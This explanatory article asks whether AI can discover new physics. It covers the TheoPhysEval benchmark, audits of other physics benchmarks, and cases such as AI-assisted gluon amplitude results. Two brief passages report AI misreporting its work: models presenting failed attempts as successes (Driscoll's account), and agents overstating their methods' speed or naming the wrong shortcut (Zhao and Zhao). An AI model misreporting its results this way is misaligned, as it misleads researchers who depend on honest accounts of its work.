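# Can superintelligent AI discover new physics on its own, and what would that take?

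## What counts as discovering new physics, and what counts as doing it alone?

Theoretical physicists have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work such as calculations, literature searches and finding mistakes in old papers, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). A separate question is whether an AI system far more capable than any human scientist could find new physics with nobody directing it. This question gets attention partly because several heads of AI companies treat new physics as the mark of a superhuman machine.

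OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told students at Cambridge in 2023 that he would not call a system superintelligent unless it could discover new physics, and he doubted that training on human text would be enough to produce such a system, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis wants to apply human-level AI to physics first, and he has proposed rediscovering general relativity as a test of whether an AI has reached that level, Kanchwala wrote in *'It's Soon'* (2026). When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk suggested that the model might find "new physics" by the end of 2026, Scientific American reported.

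Hassabis, Altman and Musk all sell AI systems, but they mean different things by discovering new physics. Hassabis's test requires a theory of Einstein's rank, while Musk did not say what would count. Altman later named quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to join gravity with quantum mechanics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed solving it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, if the machine could also explain why it chose the problem.

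### The systems in question

Most of the systems in this debate are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Engineers usually then train it further to reason towards solutions, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. By itself the model only produces text. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools, such as code and web search, over many steps. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on research problems in theoretical physics, uses the word in this sense.

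Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, much as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less demanding. One common definition, which IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* repeats, requires only that the technology match human abilities at most tasks. People use both terms loosely, and Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that no clear boundary separates them. His own definition of superintelligence requires a system to be flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever anyone could predict. Nobody has yet shown a system that meets either his definition or Bostrom's. A machine that outdid every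 living physicist but still made occasional mistakes could easily meet Bostrom's definition but would fail Zenil's.

### Three meanings of "new physics"

Particle physicists use "new physics" to mean anything that their current best theory of particles leaves out. Company announcements and news reports use the term much more broadly, for achievements that differ in difficulty and in what it takes to confirm them.

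The most modest is a *new result in a known theory*: a previously unknown consequence of accepted physics, which someone establishes by derivation or calculation. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, were studying collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force inside atomic nuclei. The theory of gluons was by then more than a decade old, but extracting predictions from it was painful. For two gluons that collide and produce four, the standard method requires the sum of 220 diagrams, each of which stands for a long algebraic expression. Parke and Taylor found that for a large class of these collisions, with any number n of gluons, the sum collapses to a single line. Suppose that gluons 1 and 2 spin in the opposite sense to all the others (counting every gluon as outgoing). Then, to a first approximation, each ordering of the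 gluons adds to the probability of the collision an amount proportional to

(p₁·p₂)⁴ / [(p₁·p₂)(p₂·p₃)…(pₙ·p₁)]

where p₁ is the momentum of gluon 1, p₂ that of gluon 2, and so on. The formula involves no new particle or force. It had been implicit in the equations since physicists first wrote them down in 1973. A recent AI claim belongs in the same class. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had taken a significant step towards solving the Yang–Mills mass gap problem, and five outside physicists accepted the proof on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. That problem concerns the mathematical footing of theories that physicists already use.

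A *new law found in data* is a previously unknown regularity or phenomenon that someone extracts from measurements. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his team in Leiden were cooling mercury with liquid helium to see how its electrical resistance behaved near absolute zero. At about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, the resistance abruptly vanished. Some physicists had expected it to fall gradually, and others had expected it to rise again as the electrons froze in place. Kamerlingh Onnes had discovered superconductivity, but nobody had a working theory of it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer developed one in 1957.

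A *new fundamental theory* replaces or extends the accepted basic laws and survives experimental test. The standard example is general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but under Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time around mass and energy. Where gravity is weak and motion is slow, its predictions almost exactly match those of Newton's law, so it kept the old theory's successes. Elsewhere, the two theories differ in small effects that astronomers could measure.

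The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were regularities in Tycho Brahe's observations until Newton derived them from a theory of gravity some seventy years later. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, between "theory building", which starts from principles and calculates whether a model reproduces known results, and "theory discovery", which starts from large sets of data and infers what theory could have produced them. Theory discovery in this sense might produce a new law or, with luck, a new fundamental theory.

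Fundamental physics still rests on two theories, general relativity and the Standard Model. General relativity covers gravity, from falling apples to black holes and the expansion of the universe. The Standard Model, which physicists assembled in the 1960s and 1970s, covers the known particles of matter and the other three forces (electromagnetic, weak and strong). Among other gaps, it contains no particle that could make up the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. The Standard Model is a quantum theory and general relativity is not. At low energies, physicists can apply the usual quantum recipe to gravity, and they treat general relativity as an effective theory, one that is accurate over a limited range of energies or distances and leaves out what happens beyond it. At around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, the recipe breaks down because the calculations require an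 endless list of new constants that only measurement could supply. That is roughly a million billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Markus Aspelmeyer, a physicist who works on measuring gravity at very small scales, said in Rudolphina's *Wittgenstein Award 2026* that nobody knows whether the candidate theories of quantum gravity describe nature, because gravity is so weak that no one has managed to test them. New proposals keep appearing, including a November 2026 preprint that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran produced with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that drew mixed reactions, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

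### From question to test

Physics research has roughly five stages. Someone chooses a question, turns it into a calculation or an experiment, does the work, checks it, and tests the result against nature.

Einstein's route to general relativity went through all five, some of them more than once. From 1907 on, his question was how gravity could fit with special relativity. Turning that question into equations took most of the next eight years and the help of a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, who pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces. The work also included calculating Mercury's orbit. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the orbit from an early version of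 the equations and got 18 arcseconds. The final equations of 1915 gave 43.

Checking a result means working out whether it follows from its assumptions, while testing it means finding out whether those assumptions hold in nature. In the failed attempt of 1913, the 18 arcseconds did follow from the equations Einstein had then, but the assumptions behind them did not hold in nature. A new result in a known theory needs little further testing against nature, because experimenters have already tested the theory. A new fundamental theory has to be accepted or rejected on the basis of such tests.

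In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew the process of discovery as a loop. The scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms, deduces particular consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy (2026) uses that drawing in *LLMs can't jump* to argue about the limits of language models. According to The Decoder, Deutsch similarly describes science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, then criticising and testing them, and he denies that it consists of extracting theories from data. In his view, choosing the problem is part of the intellectual achievement, and a machine given its problem by someone else has skipped that part.

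How the effort divides among the stages varies a great deal. Daniel Harlow, a theorist at MIT, told Understanding AI that most of the effort in his own specialty goes into deciding what to do, and that he is about 95 percent finished by the time he has something to calculate. Chandra and colleagues make the same point about theory in general: the main aim is to construct theories of the physical world, then one has to put the right questions to the theory and convert them into concrete calculations, and only late in the process does anyone face a calculation with a checkable answer. The order is not strict either. The original problem may turn out too hard, and a good researcher then finds a related one that is easier and just as interesting. John Sous, a physicist at Yale University, puts the start of interesting physics earlier still, at the moment when someone meets a confusing phenomenon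 and builds a model to explain it. He called that process "very artistic" in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

### Degrees of autonomy

No physicist works entirely alone. Einstein relied on Grossmann's mathematics and other people's observations of Mercury, and British astronomers photographed the 1919 solar eclipse to test whether the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicted. Historians still credit him with the theory. It would be odd to deny a machine credit for a discovery because people had built the telescope. It is more useful to call a system's work autonomous to the extent that no human chose the question, steered the work or selected the output. We can measure that extent by asking who did what at each stage.

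Fleming and colleagues, a large group of particle theorists at American universities and national laboratories, describe three roles for AI that fit this scheme. They wrote their paper in October 2026 in response to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI.

A *supervised research assistant* does demanding work with close human guidance and feedback. People choose the question and check the results, and they share the work in between with the machine. As examples, the theorists list an AI-guided discovery of an unexpected connection between different knot invariants (quantities that stay the same however one deforms the knot), which led to a proven theorem, and compact formulas for certain gluon amplitudes, the kind of object that Parke and Taylor worked on.

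An *autonomous scientific assistant* completes tasks without supervision when a well-established method exists. The tasks may be complex, but they need little new insight. Such an assistant might run the same calculation across a family of hypothetical particle models to see which ones existing experiments rule out, or search the enormous range of possible string theories, which are candidate theories of quantum gravity. Humans still decide what is worth doing and how to do it.

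An *autonomous scientist* would work on nontrivial research problems itself. At the extreme, it would generate hypotheses, explore them and use what it learned to form the next ones, in a closed loop without human involvement. Fleming and colleagues treat this role as one the field has yet to try out. They suggest formal theory, the mathematical end of the subject, as the natural testing ground because the data come from definitions and a system can check its results without physical experiments. That is sensible advice for engineers, but a success there would most likely be a new result in a known theory.

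Real projects often fall between these roles, because a machine may take over one stage and leave the stages before and after it to people. At Yale, Logan Wright's team studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. People set up the experiment, and Anthropic's language model Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, though it did not choose the research question. It can do a week's worth of human work in one night, The News International reported. Another researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then left them to pick a topic and draft a paper together. The models finished in hours, but people spent weeks checking the calculations, according to Sky News Arabia's *Will Artificial Intelligence Achieve a Breakthrough in Physics?*

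Selection is the human contribution easiest to overlook. If a system produces a thousand candidate results and a researcher publishes the one that holds up, the researcher has done some of the discovering, even without advising the system during the runs. Reporting only the successful run makes the system look more autonomous than it was.

Verifying a claim also takes different work for different kinds of discovery, and sometimes the obstacle is equipment. No laboratory outside Leiden could make liquid helium until 1923, so for twelve years no outside group could repeat Kamerlingh Onnes's measurement.

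| Kind of new physics | What would verify it | The historical case |
|---|---|---|
| New result in a known theory | A proof, or an independent calculation that agrees | Parke and Taylor offered their general formula as a well-supported guess; Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it in 1988 |
| New law found in data | Repeated measurements, with other samples and equipment, that rule out error and chance | Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory found the same effect in tin and lead soon after mercury |
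| New fundamental theory | Agreement with everything the old theory got right, and successful predictions where the two differ | Mercury's orbit in 1915, then the bending of starlight at the eclipse of 1919 |

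## Which parts of a theoretical physicist's work can AI already do alone?

A theorist can now give an AI agent a well-posed calculation and usually get the right answer. The best evidence comes from TheoPhysEval, a benchmark of 50 research problems that Chandra and colleagues released in October 2026. Its topics range from the flow of fluid over a flat plate to the viruses that infect bacteria and the quantum theory of black holes. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in about a day without AI, but Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

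The project began around May 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, Understanding AI reported. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Contributors sometimes took results from their notes, but more often they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one.

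Each agent received a single prompt and no hints. On the "isolated" track it could write and run code, and on the "realistic" track it could also search the web. Every agent had one attempt at each problem on each track, with a limit of eight hours (20 for a group of linked problems about electrons in materials). Because a formula can be written in many equivalent forms, the organisers plugged in specific values and graded the resulting numbers.

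| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Astra costs about $2.30 per problem. Each agent ran only once, so the three-problem gap between Astra and Opus could easily be luck. GLM did better without the web mainly because it made a single sign error early in the linked problems on the realistic track and carried it through the rest. The gap between the top two agents and the other three is too large to explain by this kind of luck.

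Most agents performed about as well without web access, although many of the problems rely on formulas from particular papers. One problem uses the notation of a 2016 paper on black holes, and a human would have to look up the paper to understand the question. Astra and Opus solved it offline. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

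At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90 percent of the problems. The organisers gave it the human solutions and asked it to find its errors, but its response attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work, and corrected the answer key. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told Understanding AI that he now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day, and that it produces comments on nearly all of them.

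This episode also gives a rough human baseline, which the benchmark otherwise lacks. If Astra's score rose from just under 90 percent to 98, then about five of the 50 expert solutions were wrong, even though the experts had chosen the problems themselves. This makes it more believable that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, as Chandra and colleagues suggest. However, some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, so answers may have leaked to the companies that train the models. The organisers also looked hardest at the answers on which Astra and the experts disagreed, so they would have missed a mistake that both had made.

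### One problem, step by step

One of the 50 problems asks for the "Page time" of a "black string". In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly give off radiation. Quantum mechanics links this radiation to the hole that emitted it, and entanglement entropy measures how strong the link is. In Hawking's calculation the entropy rises for as long as the hole radiates. Don Page argued in 1993 that if black holes don't destroy information, the entropy must eventually stop rising, and physicists call that moment the Page time.

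To calculate it, theorists often use a simplified universe called anti-de Sitter space, whose geometry gives it an outer edge. In such a universe entropy becomes a matter of areas. A formula that Shinsei Ryu and Takayanagi Tadashi proposed in 2006 reads

S = A / 4G

where S is the entropy, G is Newton's constant (in units that set the other constants of nature to 1), and A is the area of the smallest surface that stretches from a chosen place on the edge into the interior.

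The universe in this problem has four dimensions, counting time. Two membranes, called branes, form its walls. Each is tilted π/10, or 18 degrees, from the vertical, and they meet at the edge of the space along a line called the defect. The black string is a black hole stretched along one direction from one brane to the other. It has two outside regions that connect only through its interior, and each region has its own defect.

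Two kinds of surface then compete to be the smallest. One kind runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. The other runs from the defect on one side, through the interior of the black string, to the defect on the other side. Its area grows, because the interior stretches as time passes. The entropy follows the growing surface for as long as that one is smaller, and levels off once the two areas are equal. So the Page time t is the solution of

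A(through the interior, at time t) = A(defect to brane)

and the temperature stated in the problem, 1/2π, fixes the units in which to measure t.

Chandra and colleagues break the solution into four steps. The solver must first find a 2020 paper by Raju, Karch and others on the same question in five dimensions, then rewrite its equations for four. The new equations have no closed-form solution, so the third step is to write a program that solves them numerically. The equations break down at the end points of the surface, so the program has to use an approximation there. Elsewhere it uses a method called shooting, in which it guesses how the surface starts, follows it to the far end, measures how far it misses, and adjusts the guess. The last step is to compare the areas and read off the time.

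Raju spent about a day on this, starting from his own earlier calculation. He and his co-authors think only a few other people could have done it before modern agents existed, and that those people would have needed several days. Astra and Opus solved it on both tracks. The other three agents failed on both, making mistakes an expert would spot. With web search, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Offline, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces, which the problem calls for.

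Chandra and colleagues call this "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result. Nobody had published this number before, but the 2020 paper had already shown why the set-up was interesting and which surfaces mattered. The problem statement also names the surfaces to compare. Supervisors often give new graduate students exercises like this, and researchers sometimes turn them into minor papers.

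The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The equation could have at most five terms, with round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The problem's author had drawn the curve from an equation with fractional derivatives, which depend on the curve's whole past and not only on its slope at one moment, and a delay term, which depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Many physicists would not call that a differential equation, and Understanding AI described the problem as something of a trick question. Chandra and colleagues admit that it plays on words. They kept it because real researchers also have to work back from imperfect data to the process behind them, and sometimes have to drop an assumption to do so. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye. In a separate chat, Astra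 guessed that the equation needed fractional and delay terms, but it never searched thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

### Why other benchmarks gave lower scores

AI has looked much weaker at physics on other tests. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced CritPt, a set of 70 challenges that physicists wrote to resemble frontier research. The paper reported that even GPT-5, then among the strongest models, had minimal success on full challenges. Progress since then looked modest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, a score of 32.3 percent on CritPt.

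In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, mostly physicists at Yale, checked whether the tests were at fault. They audited six benchmarks and sorted the apparent mistakes by cause. They found defects in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they examined, repaired 19 and dropped two. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5 percent over four attempts on the remaining 54.

A typical defect was a missing convention. One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a certain lattice of interacting spins, but the problem does not specify which of two standard conventions it uses for the spins. Spin values are twice as large in one convention as in the other, and the energy multiplies two spins together, so there are two correct answers that differ by a factor of four.

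Grading errors lowered scores more than defective questions did. When Ansari and colleagues scored the 56 challenges with their original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol already reached 82.6 percent. They could not see CritPt's official answers or its verdicts on individual questions, so they could not tell exactly where the scoring went wrong, but they could on another benchmark, PHYBench. One of its problems is to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth, of weight P, rests on top. The automatic grader gave the model no credit for its answer, P/(3√6), although multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the official answer, √6P/18.

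The corrected scores also depend on human judgement. For CritPt, a single specialist derived each new reference answer and could use AI as long as they verified the result. On four of the other benchmarks, pairs of reviewers disagreed in 56 of 196 cases about whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault, and a third reviewer decided. Anthropic had experts correct CritPt separately, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4 percent on that version. The question sets and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but leading models scored close to 90 percent in both audits, so 32 percent is probably not a good measure of what they can do.

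PRL-Bench results are harder to interpret. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, built the benchmark from 100 papers in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading journal. In each task, an agent works through the stages of a paper's argument, with details changed so that it cannot simply recite the published result. A specialised PhD student would need more than six hours for each task. GPT-5.4 got the best score, 51 out of 100, when run in an agent that explores several approaches and keeps notes on what it has learned. It scored 45 in a simpler loop of reasoning and acting.

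Several differences from TheoPhysEval lower that number. GPT-5.4 is older than Astra, and the agents had no web search and could take at most 50 steps. They also had to satisfy a list of criteria at every stage, while TheoPhysEval marks only the final answer. A language model marked the work, and PRL-Bench was not among the six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, so it is unclear whether its score is too low. The age of the model probably matters a good deal. DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 43 on PRL-Bench in the better agent, and its successor V4.1-Flash solved about half of TheoPhysEval. That gap would probably be wider if TheoPhysEval were simply a much easier test.

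Ansari and colleagues also looked at the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong after the corrections. In some, it answered a slightly different question from the one asked. In others, it ignored a special case that the question allowed, or took a correct result from a paper on a related quantity and kept a minus sign that didn't apply. Opus made a similar mistake in TheoPhysEval when it had web search, but not offline. It took its starting conditions from a relevant paper, although the problem specified different ones.

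### Choosing what to calculate

Part of the work that comes before a calculation is to recognise that an unfamiliar problem is a familiar one in disguise. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, tested this skill on six textbook problems about the Ising model, in which every site of a lattice holds a tiny magnet that points up or down. To predict how the whole system behaves, a physicist adds up one term for every possible arrangement of the magnets:

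Z = Σ exp(−βH)

Here H is the energy of an arrangement and β is the inverse of the temperature. With n magnets there are 2ⁿ arrangements, so for large n the sum is impossible to compute in practice unless the problem's structure provides a shortcut.

In one of the six problems, the forces between magnets look random. The force between magnets i and j is proportional to ξᵢξⱼ, where each ξ is a fixed number, either +1 or −1. If each magnet's state sᵢ is also +1 or −1, defining σᵢ = ξᵢsᵢ turns ξᵢξⱼsᵢsⱼ into σᵢσⱼ. This removes the randomness and leaves a model of an ordinary magnet that physicists solved long ago.

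Agents had to name the shortcut, say how the computing time grows with n, and write a program that calculates Z. They could revise when a numerical check on a small system failed, and this often led them to correct values of Z. But some agents passed the numerical checks after naming the wrong kind of shortcut, or claimed that their method was faster than it was. The study is small, and the best model in it, Claude Opus 4.7, has since had several successors. Still, it shows that an agent can get the right number while misunderstanding why a problem is solvable, and TheoPhysEval grades only the numbers. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, though they did not score it.

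Choosing the question comes even earlier. Daniel Harlow, the MIT theorist who calculates only when the work is nearly over, told Understanding AI that he mainly uses language models to catch up on distant parts of physics and find ideas to borrow. He finds that helpful, but it has not transformed his work. The change has been much greater for Karch, who keeps agents running around the clock. Matthew Schwartz at Harvard had 20 sessions open during an interview, with 10 to 20 agents in each. (OpenAI gives Karch his subscription and Anthropic gives Schwartz computing time, so neither pays full price.) AI can evidently take over more of a physicist's job when more of that job is calculation.

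Chandra and colleagues call the sense of which problems are interesting "taste". They write that physicists share it to some extent but are far from a consensus. When they asked agents to come up with new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a human might find uninteresting. The agents were also poor at changing direction when a problem proved too hard. Chandra and colleagues say that these are impressions from their own work and from conversations, that they cannot quantify them, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

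Researchers could measure taste, at least crudely, by mixing questions from agents with questions from physicists, hiding who wrote which, and asking specialists to rank them. But specialists might mark down a good question because it looked strange, so a better test would be to wait a few years and see which questions led to something. That delay may be part of why models have improved faster at calculation, since developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check within minutes.

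Karch believes that human physicists learn concepts by working through enough calculations. The models have been trained on far more worked physics than any student has seen, but they still lack taste if Chandra and colleagues are right. Working through calculations may not be enough to develop taste, or taste may appear with further training.

Cheap calculation might also make taste less important. An agent could work through thousands of mediocre questions at under $3 each, and a few might turn out to matter. But somebody would still have to recognise those few, and physicists already struggle to read all the papers AI helps produce.

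The most direct test is to give agents open problems. Ansari and colleagues did this with several problems in theoretical physics, using agent software of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. This was one team's attempt, made in or before September 2026, and does not show that other systems would fail. A month later OpenAI announced its advance on the Yang–Mills mass gap. The model did not come up with that question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had stated precisely in 2000, offering a million dollars for the answer.

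## What new results in theoretical physics has AI produced, and how much was its own work?

People began claiming that AI had done original theoretical physics months before the top-scoring agents in TheoPhysEval were released. The cases so far range from a formula for colliding gluons to a proposed quantum theory of gravity. Physicists dispute several of them, and most involve someone who works for an AI company or had access to its unreleased models.

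### An idea from GPT-5

In December 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article he based on an idea from OpenAI's GPT-5. The article examines whether physicists could change the basic equation of quantum mechanics without contradicting relativity. The equation is linear, meaning the sum of two solutions is also a solution. GPT-5's idea was to test nonlinear alternatives with a version of quantum theory that Tomonaga Shin'ichirō and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s, in which time can advance by different amounts in different places. Relativity requires that when time advances in two distant places, the outcome does not depend on which advances first. The article derives a mathematical condition from this requirement and argues that nonlinear theories violate it.

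Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, studied the article and eventually decided that it was wrong. Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI was now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers". Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the article nonsense. One of his readers explained that it uses criteria that would show something other than what it sets out to show. A second reader, who had not yet read the article in detail, thought "nonsense" was too harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant.

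If Oppenheim is right, Hsu, the language models that checked the work, and the journal's referees all missed the mistake. Readers of the article would also have struggled to tell how much of it came from AI. According to another comment on Woit's post, the acknowledgements mention only peripheral uses of AI, and Hsu used a separate paper to describe GPT-5's part in setting the direction of the research. Woit added that Hsu is an AI entrepreneur who stands to benefit if people believe AI can now do theoretical physics.

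Kevin Driscoll, who also commented there, had spent probably more than 100 hours trying to get language models to make progress on small questions left open in his thesis. He found that they tried known methods, roughly in order of how similar the original problems were to his, and presented a failed attempt as a success when those methods ran out. This is one person's experience with the models of late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. But it would explain how a long, technically fluent argument could reach a wrong conclusion.

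### Gluon amplitudes that were supposed to be zero

A better-supported result followed two months later. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that a class of gluon collisions that physicists had often presumed impossible can happen, at least in a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time.

An amplitude is the number physicists use to calculate the probability that a collision between certain particles will produce certain others. They compute it by adding up contributions from diagrams. The simplest are tree diagrams, whose lines branch but never form a loop, and these usually give a good first approximation. Each gluon spins either with its direction of motion or against it, and physicists label these cases plus and minus. Parke and Taylor's formula covers collisions with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons.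 With only one minus gluon, the standard tree-level answer was zero whenever more than three gluons took part.

The usual argument that the amplitude is zero starts with the gluons' polarisation vectors. Each of the n gluons has one, which describes the direction in which its field oscillates. An amplitude is a plain number, so each polarisation vector must form a dot product with either another polarisation vector or a momentum. The definition of the vectors leaves some freedom, which physicists can use to make all the dot products between polarisation vectors zero. A nonzero term would then have to pair every polarisation vector with a momentum. But momenta enter only where the lines of a diagram meet, and a tree diagram with n gluons contributes at most n − 2 of them. Every term therefore includes a dot product between two polarisation vectors, which makes it zero.

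This argument has a gap. The momentum of a massless particle such as a gluon splits into two pairs of numbers, written λ and λ̃, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. To make the dot products vanish, the argument uses the minus gluon's λ to define every plus gluon's polarisation vector. If the minus gluon's λ arrow lies along the same line as a plus gluon's, that definition requires dividing by zero. This choice of λ is then unavailable, so the argument proves nothing in that case.

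In ordinary spacetime this makes little difference, because λ fixes the direction of λ̃. If all the gluons' λ arrows line up, their λ̃ arrows do too, and the gluons travel in parallel. In Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space, λ and λ̃ are independent, so all the λ arrows can lie along one line while the λ̃ arrows point in different directions. Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime, and they proved that amplitudes with one minus gluon can be nonzero only in this regime. No experiment could set up such a collision, but theorists calculate in spaces like this because the results can reveal structure that is hard to see in the ordinary equations.

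Physicists did much of the work before they used AI successfully. Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, David Skinner of Cambridge and Andrew Strominger of Harvard already suspected that the amplitudes were not always zero, and Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*. The expression for three gluons is a single sign, plus or minus one. For four gluons it has two terms, for five it has eight, and for six it has 32, each a product of several signs. The three physicists could not simplify it, and ChatGPT did not help when they tried it in the spring of 2025.

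Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, joined OpenAI that October, on leave from Vanderbilt University. He invited Strominger to visit the company and bring a hard problem. Strominger chose this one because joint efforts to solve it had failed and the question was clear enough to give to an AI model. Lupsasca expected the model to fail too.

The breakthrough came in a narrower region, where the one minus gluon comes in and all the plus gluons go out. The long expressions shrink there. The 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four brackets, and the cases with three, four and five gluons have the same form. GPT-5.2 Pro, which any paying customer could use, proposed a formula for every n:

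A = ½[s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½[s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)] × … × ½[s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2+3+…+(n−1))]

Here A is the amplitude without some standard factors, and gluon 1 is the incoming one. s(i, j) is +1 if the shorter turn from the λ̃ arrow of gluon i to that of gluon j is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. An expression like 2+3 means the sum of the arrows of gluons 2 and 3.

With four gluons, the formula has two brackets. Suppose the three outgoing gluons have the arrows (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 1). All four arrows must add up to zero, so the incoming gluon has (−3, −6). Every turn in the formula is then clockwise, so each bracket contributes 1 and A = 1. If the outgoing arrows are (1, 4), (1, 0) and (1, 3), both signs in the second bracket flip and A = −1. If they are (1, 4), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the signs in the second bracket cancel and A = 0. A can only be 1, −1 or 0, however many gluons take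 part.

An unreleased OpenAI model then spent 12 hours on a proof. The physicists started it in a fresh session, gave it their findings so far, and left it to work. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, it arrived at the same formula and proved it with a technique that was new to them. This probably explains why some press reports, such as NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, credit both the formula and the proof to the 12-hour run.

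The published proof starts from a recursion relation, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons out of smaller pieces and gives the same answer as adding up all the diagrams. The rule covers every way of cutting the ordered list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. In the narrower region, every group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so only the cut that puts each gluon in its own group is left. A little algebra turns the remaining term into the formula.

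The team spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion relation and tested it against several general rules that gluon amplitudes must obey. One of these was Weinberg's soft theorem, which says how an amplitude must change as one gluon's energy shrinks to zero. The formula does not obviously obey these rules, so passing the tests is good evidence that it is right. However, the physicists who ran the tests also wrote the paper, and some had ties to OpenAI. The company's announcement lists Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, under OpenAI's name, and Strominger finished the project as OpenAI's guest.

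*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, a later paper that appeared in August 2026, reviews the standard argument that the amplitudes are zero, then notes the nonzero expressions in the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues say their amplitudes could also resolve a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of gluons, though they say the amplitudes' role in the full theory is still unclear. The puzzle is that tree diagrams should reproduce everything in the corresponding classical theory, which has many complicated solutions, but physicists had thought that nearly all of those diagrams added up to zero.

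People picked the problem, suspected the answer, found the gap in the standard argument and worked out the cases up to six gluons. The models then spotted a pattern in those cases and proved it, which matches the role of supervised research assistant that Fleming and colleagues describe. Lupsasca called the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI", which seems too generous to the AI, although the models did complete the steps on which three specialists had got stuck. Strominger said that the specialists might have found a clever trick the next day, or never.

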